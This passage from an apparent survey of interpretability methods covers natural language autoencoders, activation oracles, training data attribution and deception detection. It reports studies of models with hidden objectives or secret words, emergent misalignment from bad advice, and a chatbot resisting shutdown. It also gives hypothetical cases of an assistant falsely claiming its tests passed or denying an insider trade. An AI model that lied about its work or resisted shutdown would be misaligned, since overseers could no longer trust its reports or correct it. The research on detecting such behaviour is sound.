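where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

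Training has two stages.

1. **Supervised start.** A plain copy of the model writes nonsense, since it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
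2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's guess comes. Training makes the better descriptions more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the first stage keeps the text readable. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The second stage needs no labels, which is a major advantage because nobody has a list of correct descriptions for activations. But Claude wrote the first-stage summaries by guessing from the text, without seeing the activations.

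### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

Imagine an NLA whose descriptions are all accurate. Now change the verbaliser so that it writes "cat" wherever it used to write "dog", and the reverse, and change the reconstructor so that it switches the words back before reading. Every guess stays the same, so the loss does too, but every description of a dog is now false. The same trick works for any reversible rewriting *f* of the descriptions. If the new reconstructor is *R′(z) = R(f⁻¹(z))*, then

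*R′(f(z)) = R(f⁻¹(f(z))) = R(z)*

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar flaw in the consistency loss for truth probes. The loss alone doesn't favour truth, so any tendency towards true descriptions must come partly from the supervised start and the penalty for drifting from it.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the starting point of training matters. They trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) normally on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and another starting from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements about the text. Claude then checked the claims in each NLA's descriptions against the text.

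| Starting summaries | Final FVE | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but almost every claim from the second NLA remained false. The training was much better at removing irrelevant material than at correcting false claims. When Zhang and Turner added the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies carries no information about the activation.

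The result is a little less damaging than it looks. Even Claude's false summaries almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A small true part of each summary may therefore account for most of the FVE. The experiment also used a small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for it.

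Šekrst and Geld make a similar argument about single clauses. Take a description that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, in which case the second half can be false at no cost. (When they write that NLAs "identify" activations, they mean only that the text picks them out.)

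The loss can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "It's horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor must output a single direction. If it outputs "right", its squared error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, which averages to 2, the same as without the description. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing down the possible activations. In three open models, it kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth of false claims.

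### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Since a good FVE isn't enough, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence. One test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers then did the following:

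1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor to get two activations.
3. They subtracted the first from the second and added the difference, suitably scaled, to the model's real activation at the line break.

With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked in only about half of the samples, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

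The test shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a matching change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true. Because the steering vector comes from the two texts, it might have pushed the model towards "mouse" even if the model had planned no rhyme at that point. It might also have made "mouse" more likely everywhere.

A second experiment addresses the worry about promoting a word. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but not that it must hold a belief about rewards. It could equally hold a representation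 of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

The verbaliser could in theory hide information in punctuation or word order that a human reader would never notice. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions are true, because rewording or translating a false statement leaves it false.

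### Confabulation and recurring themes

A confabulation is a specific but false claim in a machine-written description of an activation. To count confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split descriptions into claims and check each one against the text the target model had been reading. Zhang and Turner report that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, claims about the theme of the text were true 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentions.

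The NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models do worse. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in these NLAs' descriptions. In one example from a Qwen NLA, the text gives a performer's stage name and real name. The description correctly says that the subject is someone's real name, but gives the invented names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still informative enough for a language model that saw only the description to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

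These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the *model*. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text doesn't state or imply it, which could include a correct claim about what the model was planning to write, such as the rabbit.

It is unclear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved, which agrees with the fall from 21% to 7.6% in Zhang and Turner's normal run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect training to reduce confabulation, because deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the difference was noisy, and false claims close to the subject helped reconstruction more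 than unrelated ones, so training still gives them some reward.

They advise reading descriptions for themes and giving a specific claim more weight when it recurs at several positions. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier ones. This makes sense, since an invented name will often change from one token to the next while the subject stays the same. The rule doesn't help with errors that share a cause. If the starting summaries had taught the verbaliser to describe every hesitant reply as deceptive, that claim would recur at every position. The researchers also tested the rule only on claims about the text. Overseers most want claims about what the model believes or intends, and nobody knows how often those are true.

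Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced confabulation by adding 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. (Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper, so this isn't an outside check.)

### Descriptions that only restate the text

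A description can be true and still reveal nothing about the model if it only repeats the model's input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods for putting activations into words against a language model that saw only the input text. The text-only model matched or beat these methods on tests that involved extracting facts.

A better test is to ask for something the text doesn't state. Bazzani and Mossing asked the open model Qwen3-8B to name the native language of essay writers, the period of old books and the age group of bloggers. Under nearly every phrasing of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the documents. So the activations seem to hold information that the model doesn't report when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs gave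 no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Knowing what an activation holds evidently doesn't make it easy to tell what the behaviour depends on.

Another test uses models trained to play Taboo, each of which gives hints about a secret word but never says it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the Taboo version and gave the difference to an NLA. Its descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The researchers also found that an NLA can usually be reused on a lightly modified copy of its model without retraining, though reconstruction got noticeably worse for the largest model they tried.

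### The layer and token matter

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve Taboo models and found the secret word in the descriptions of only 14% to 27% of token positions, so someone who read the description of a single token would most likely miss it. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the word appeared far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else.

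Describing the activation at every token isn't practical for long conversations, because each description takes about 500 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. For the secret word, wider averages did steadily worse because they diluted the few useful positions. When the model had invented something, such as a licence record it couldn't look up, signs of this were spread throughout the invented passage, so wider averages did better until they extended beyond it. The best width depends on how the information is spread out, which an investigator usually won't know in advance.

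The layer matters just as much. An NLA normally reads one layer, which for most of Anthropic's NLAs is about two thirds of the way through the model. For six of the Taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing's NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in a model with a planted hidden objective. An NLA trained just before the middle of the network produced terms related to the objective, but one trained at the two-thirds point did not. Bazzani and Mossing therefore built a version that reads 28 layers at once, which roughly matched or outperformed the ordinary NLA on their tests.

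Longer training doesn't always help. In one set of experiments, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to reveal a book's period.

An NLA therefore can't replace localisation. The researcher has to choose a layer and a token before the NLA can describe anything, and if the description leaves something out, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Researchers also can't tell which part of the activation led to a given phrase. A probe or a sparse autoencoder feature comes with a direction that they can remove, but getting one from an NLA's sentence takes an edit like the one for "rabbit".

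### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and many tasks in which the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations. On one set of Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

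Questioning an oracle is convenient because an NLA's description may never mention the property of interest, but the question also gives the oracle something to guess from. When Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA mentioned Russian without being asked about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this is stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. They also trained oracles, and found that simply rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10%. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

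In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested whether oracles read the model's state or just recover the nearby words. They gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in its reasoning about either version. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly named the missing fact. In another test, which involved predicting the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept returning 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8369. When the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, however, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

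Some of the poor results came from the scoring. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. Scoring it by the relative strength of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so its outputs contained information that a fixed cut-off missed.

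Their improved oracles still confabulate often. A simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight samples agree. For the secret words, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% but left four fifths of the cases unanswered. Like the rule about recurring themes, this filter works best on errors that vary, so it might not have caught the oracle that kept answering 10 and 12.

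## Training data attribution: which examples caused a behaviour

The methods so far examine a finished model, whereas training data attribution ranks training examples to look for the ones that caused a behaviour. If a model refuses to discuss museum swords, the cause might be a few hundred examples in which an assistant declines every question about weapons. Auditors can also use this kind of ranking to search training data for signs of a hidden objective, and developers can use it to look for a spurious signal they can't yet name.

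The direct way to test whether a training example caused a behaviour is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Retraining separately for each of millions of examples would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the result instead.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. Let *θ* be the trained model's weights and *L(z, θ)* its loss on example *z*, which is high when the model finds the text improbable. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. If the loss on *z* now counts a little extra, by an amount *ε*, the lowest point moves. The gradient of the total loss must be zero at the new lowest point too, and this condition determines how the weights move:

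*dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)*

Let *f* be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule,

*influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)*

- *∇L(z, θ)* is the gradient of the loss on the training example. Training on *z* pushes the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- *∇f(θ)* records how much the behaviour changes when each weight changes slightly.
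- *H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movement in directions where the rest of the training data holds the weights firmly, and enlarges it where they are loose.

Adding a copy of *z* to a set of *N* examples means setting *ε* to 1/*N*, so the predicted change in *f* is the influence divided by *N*. Removing a copy reverses the sign of the predicted change.

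For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian *H* has 64 billion billion entries. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) replaces *H* with a similar matrix that never has negative curvature, plus a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. It approximates this matrix with EK-FAC, a method that treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then corrects the scale along each of the resulting directions. This made the calculation possible for models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only for the MLP parameters and only over part of the training data.

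These changes also mean that the estimate predicts only what would happen if the model learned slightly more from *z* while staying close to its present weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this narrower target, and they acknowledge that influence functions have matched actual retraining poorly. An influence score, like an input attribution score, is therefore a reason to suspect an example, but localising the behaviour to that example requires changing the training data and retraining.

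The rankings can still be suggestive. In one case, a chatbot said it didn't want to be shut down. The most influential texts for an 810-million-parameter model merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". The top result for the 52-billion-parameter model was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay.

### A fact and a name pattern

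Suppose a model correctly completes "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", and that only two of its weights matter. One links this particular man to Addis Ababa, and the other links the Ethiopian first name Alemayehu to the city. Let *f* be the log-probability of the answer, with *∇f* = (1, 2), so *f* is twice as sensitive to the name weight. If *H* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the influence is −*∇f·∇L*.

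| Training passage | *∇L* | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| States that Shumye died in Addis Ababa | (−2, 0) | 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2 |
| Mentions another Alemayehu and Addis Ababa | (0, −3) | 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 |

The passage that never mentions Shumye has three times the influence of the one that states the fact. This isn't a mistake in the method, because if the model answers mainly from the first name, text that strengthens the name pattern does more to produce the answer.

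Setting *H* to the identity can change the ranking, however. If the training data contain many Ethiopian names, changing the name weight may raise the loss sharply. Suppose the loss curves four times as sharply along that weight as along the others. Using the actual *H* then reduces the name passage's influence from 6 to 6/4 = 1.5, below the 2 of the passage that states the fact.

### Influential passages and passages that state the fact

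The prompt about Shumye is one of 5,415 that Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* to study a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. For each prompt, they ranked all 365 million training passages with a gradient method called TrackStar. It rescales the gradients of the passage and of the prompt's answer with an approximate Hessian, scales both to the same length and takes their dot product. For comparison, they used BM25, a standard keyword search that favours passages sharing rare words with the query and does not use the model.

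They scored the rankings in two ways. To measure how well a method finds passages that state the fact, they took 1 divided by the rank of the first such passage and averaged this over all the facts. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one extra step on each of the top ten passages separately and averaged the changes in the probability of the answer.

| Method | Average of 1/rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
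|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

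Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for finding passages that state the fact and "influence" for a passage's effect on the model, so in their terms keyword search is better at attribution. This can cause confusion, because the "attribution" in "training data attribution" usually refers to the effect.

The extra training step favours gradient methods somewhat, because a product of gradients is an estimate of the effect of one training step. The extra step also measures the effect of seeing a passage again at the end of training, which may differ from the effect the passage had originally. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns very common facts early, after which passages about them produce only small gradients.

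Chang and colleagues also compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often. They infer that better models rely more on text that contains the answer. However, the gap was still wide in the largest model.

For Shumye, the top passage was a profile of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California, followed by a comment on a song about Addis Ababa by Alemayehu Eshete. For "Disneyland is named after", it was an explanation that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Some results were irrelevant, such as a podcast about video games for a question about Cadillac. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names.

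The profile of Mariam may matter because of the shared first name or because it mentions Ethiopia several times, and the score doesn't show which. To test this, someone could change "Alemayehu" to "Robert" in the profile and repeat the extra training step. If the effect stayed the same, the first name would not be the reason. Asking what makes a training example matter is the counterpart of asking what a part of the model represents.

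### Which bad advice causes emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area starts behaving badly in many others. For instance, a model trained on bad career advice may start giving dangerous answers to medical questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether all the bad examples contribute equally to this effect.

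The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model judge the answers. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, up from under 5% before the training. To rank the examples, they used a measure *f* that rises when misaligned answers become more likely and aligned answers to the same question become less likely. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each condition, varying the random seed and the order of the data.

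As a comparison, they ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers, ranked by influence | Misaligned answers, ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 20% | about 40% | about 45% |
| Lowest 20% | almost 55% | about 47% |

Removing a random 20% made almost no difference. The WildGuard classifier did poorly partly because of the task. It correctly labelled all the examples unsafe, so the researchers had to rank them by its confidence, which nobody had calibrated for ranking.

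The increase to almost 55% suggests that the least influential examples dilute the rest. But a model trained only on them still becomes misaligned. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into tenths by influence and trained on one tenth at a time, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential 20 points below. Part of the difference may come from how well models learn the bad advice itself from each set. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full set.

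The researchers retrained the model, so this is a real localisation result, but it applies to groups of examples. Each group in the main experiment had about 1,200 examples, and removing any single example might have no measurable effect.

The examples suggest that blatantly wrong advice may do more damage than merely poor advice. One of the most influential told a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist, while one of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. To test such ideas, Paulo and colleagues had a language model score every example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the user's vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these scores changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The researchers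 admit that they "have not come to a convincing hypothesis" about why the influential examples matter. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explaining why examples matter, but in this case the method only found which ones did.

Different models also give different rankings. Paulo and colleagues trained ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, and all of them became misaligned. On bad advice about cars, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and educational advice, some pairs had negative correlations. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores worked, but generally less well than using OLMo's own. Any explanation of a text's influence therefore has to include something about the model, such as what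 it had already learned.

### Filtering a mixture of good and bad data

When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, the classifier distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence scores. When they trained on only a selected 20% of the mixture, though, both methods worked about equally well. With either method, training on the lowest-ranked examples prevented misalignment altogether, and training on the highest-ranked examples produced more misalignment than training on a random selection. When the researchers instead removed the highest-ranked 20%, influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more, even though the classifier removed more of the bad examples. This makes sense because half the mixture was bad advice and most of that advice remained after either removal, so the result depended on which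 bad examples were removed.

Recognising bad data matters more when a filter can remove all of it. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples.

| Ranking method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
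| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

Removing examples by influence score worked barely better here than removing them at random, while a language model that read the examples solved the problem. The probe's result is stranger, since it removed only about 330 more bad examples than EK-FAC, so it must have removed more of the examples that caused the behaviour.

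Rosser and Lee's main result is more discouraging for the whole approach. They gave OLMo 3 a small version of its usual assistant training and tried to remove ordinary habits by filtering the training data. These habits included using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For nearly every habit, no ranking method clearly beat removing documents at random. Refusal was the only habit that filtering reliably reduced. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the highest-ranked 10% didn't make the model produce such statements less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce bold text either.

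They also found that training on coding problems alone brought out the same habits, though some were weaker and refusal didn't increase at all. They favour the explanation that OLMo had already learned an assistant persona in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any assistant data could then bring it out. If so, no small set of examples in the later stage caused these habits, even though ranking the examples will still produce a top 10%. Their experiments used about 25,000 documents and a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, so the results of a full training run could differ.

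### Concept Influence

Influence functions usually start from particular answers, so their rankings of training examples can depend on incidental wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended violent revenge and happened to mention identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. When the researchers grouped the influential training data by sparse autoencoder features, ordinary influence functions pointed to features labelled "legal terms" and "tax relief".

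Their method replaces the answer's probability with the strength of a direction *v* that supposedly represents a concept, such as "evil". If *a(x)* is the model's activation on test input *x* at a chosen layer, then *f = v·a(x)*, and the rest of the formula stays the same:

*influence of z on v = −∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)*

For the revenge answer, this pointed to features labelled historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does something similar for individual neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features, and tests its rankings by removing or adding examples during pretraining.

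Concept Influence still requires the gradients and the Hessian, so it is as slow as the ordinary method. Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions by simplifying the formula in steps:

1. Split each gradient with the chain rule. Let *J* be the table of how the activation changes with each weight, and *g* the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. The gradient of *v·a(x)* is then *Jᵀv*, with *J* taken at the test input, and the gradient of the training loss is *Jᵀg*, with *J* taken at the training example.
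2. Set *H* to the identity. The influence becomes −*vᵀ(J_test J_trainᵀ)g*.
3. Set the product in brackets to the identity as well, which leaves −*v·g*.
4. The vector −*g* points towards activations that make the training answer more likely. Approximate it by the activation on the training answer minus the activation on the answer the model would give by itself. This version is called projection difference.
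5. Drop the model's own answer, leaving *v·a(z)*. This is the Vector Filter, and it simply measures how strong the direction is in each training example.

Kowal and colleagues call the results first-order approximations, but step 3 makes a drastic assumption. It removes the test input from the formula, as though a change learned from one text affected the activation on every other text in the same way. Step 5 also gives high scores to examples the model already imitates perfectly, even though it would learn nothing from them.

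On 1,000 examples, ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, Concept Influence 1,170, projection difference 142 and the Vector Filter 57. The advertised 20-fold speedup therefore comes from the Vector Filter, not Concept Influence.

The researchers tested all four methods on mixtures of good data with bad medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. For the "evil" trait in a Qwen model, filtering by Concept Influence worked best on all four mixtures. Training on the full insecure-code mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small, high-influence subset gave about 10. The methods that needed less compute did well when the bad data resembled the behaviour. The Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on faulty arithmetic, which is unsurprising because arithmetic errors don't resemble evil behaviour.

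The Vector Filter did best on real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. Training Qwen2-7B on all of them raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8.

### When the direction has the wrong label

The formula uses the direction but not its label, "evil". If the direction represents something else, the calculation will rank examples by their effect on that instead, and the output will not show the mistake.

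A direction that is mostly right can still cause problems. Suppose harm and confidence have perpendicular directions of length one in the model's activations, and the supposed harm direction is actually 0.8 × harm + 0.6 × confidence. The Vector Filter would then score two training examples as follows.

| Training example | Harm | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant bad advice | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
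| Confident good advice | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |

A developer who trusted the label would delete the good advice first.

Retraining may not expose the error. If most of the bad advice in a dataset is also confident, filtering out confident examples will remove much of the bad advice too, and misalignment will fall. This is plausible, because Paulo and colleagues found a correlation between overconfidence and influence. As with the truth probe, testing the label requires examples that have one property without the other, in this case confident good advice and hesitant bad advice.

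Taking the direction from the behaviour itself can reduce the dependence on labels. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B before and after it was trained on pairs of answers, one marked preferred and the other rejected. After this training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, provided they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers subtracted activations on the old answers from activations on the new ones and averaged the differences to get the direction. They then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way.

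Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining cut the harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78%. The swap left the text of every pair unchanged, so the harmful behaviour must have depended at least partly on which answer the training rewarded, not on subject matter alone. In the highest-ranked pairs, the rewarded answer was the one that complied with a harmful request. Once the researchers had built the direction, ranking all the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge. Both alternatives did better, however, when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

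### Disagreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings from separate models, and keyword overlap. Methods from different families mostly ranked the training data very differently, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Keyword methods often picked examples that merely shared a prompt template. These patterns changed little across models. A keyword search clearly can't replace an influence calculation, but the study doesn't show which family is right, because Schoenegger and Roth didn't remove examples and retrain the models.

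Agreement within families was better but uneven. Plain gradient methods and one that uses the Hessian had almost no rank correlation on average, yet the scores from one could predict which of two examples the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth's test of this prediction fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that puts every pair in the opposite order gets a perfect score. Most likely, the methods agree on some queries and reverse each other's rankings on others. Schoenegger and Roth conclude instead that methods can agree about pairs of examples while disagreeing about the full ranking, which can't be right as it stands because a full ranking consists only of its pairwise comparisons.

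Their practical advice is therefore that when a method that needs little compute is used to narrow down the data for one that needs more, both should come from the same family. If the first method reverses the order of the examples for a particular query, it will discard the most influential ones before the second method is applied.

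## Deception detection: what a detector has to recognise

For the purposes of testing, a model deceives someone if it says something it represents as false in order to mislead them. Establishing that the model's activations represent the statement as false requires identification. A detector also needs causal evidence that the model is trying to mislead, because the expected effect on the listener has to influence what the model says.

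Most research covers only the first part. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, whatever the purpose. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", which can be true by accident, so long as the model believes they are false. Lies and knowing falsehoods are easier to test for than deception but cover more, including cases where a model states a falsehood because the user told it to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) concentrates on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

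### Error, role-play, mention and lying

Suppose a coding assistant writes "All the tests passed" when two tests have failed. At least four things could be going on.

| Case | What the model represents | Why it writes the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Error: it misread the test log | The tests passed | To inform the user |
| Role-play: it is writing lines for a dishonest contractor in a story | The tests in the story failed | To write the story the user wanted |
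| Mention: it is explaining how contractors lie | The sentence is an example of a lie | To inform the user |
| Lying | Two tests failed | To get the user to accept the code |

A fact-checker would flag the error as well as the lie. A detector that responds to the topic of dishonesty would probably flag the role-play and the explanation too. Only the last row meets both parts of the definition.

Reflexes are harder to classify as deceptive or not. A model trained to end every report with "All the tests passed" might represent the failures and still write the sentence, without any aim. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, that suggests a learned habit.

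Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a similar check for models. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and deny it, but not because of the denial's effect on anyone. To rule out something like this in a language model, Shkolnikov compares a falsehood that protects the profit (denying a trade that happened) with one that gains nothing (admitting to a trade that never happened). If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, the advantage seems to influence its answer. The comparison should use the model's scores for the possible answers, because random sampling sometimes picks a false answer that the model scored lower than the true one.

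In experiments on two open model families, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the supposed mechanism behind it. But in other experiments, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured a deceptive answer, which is the kind of evidence the second part of the definition requires.

### Why reliable examples are hard to get

To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't have them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) avoids one basic mistake, counting a model as dishonest just for being wrong, by measuring honesty separately from accuracy. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

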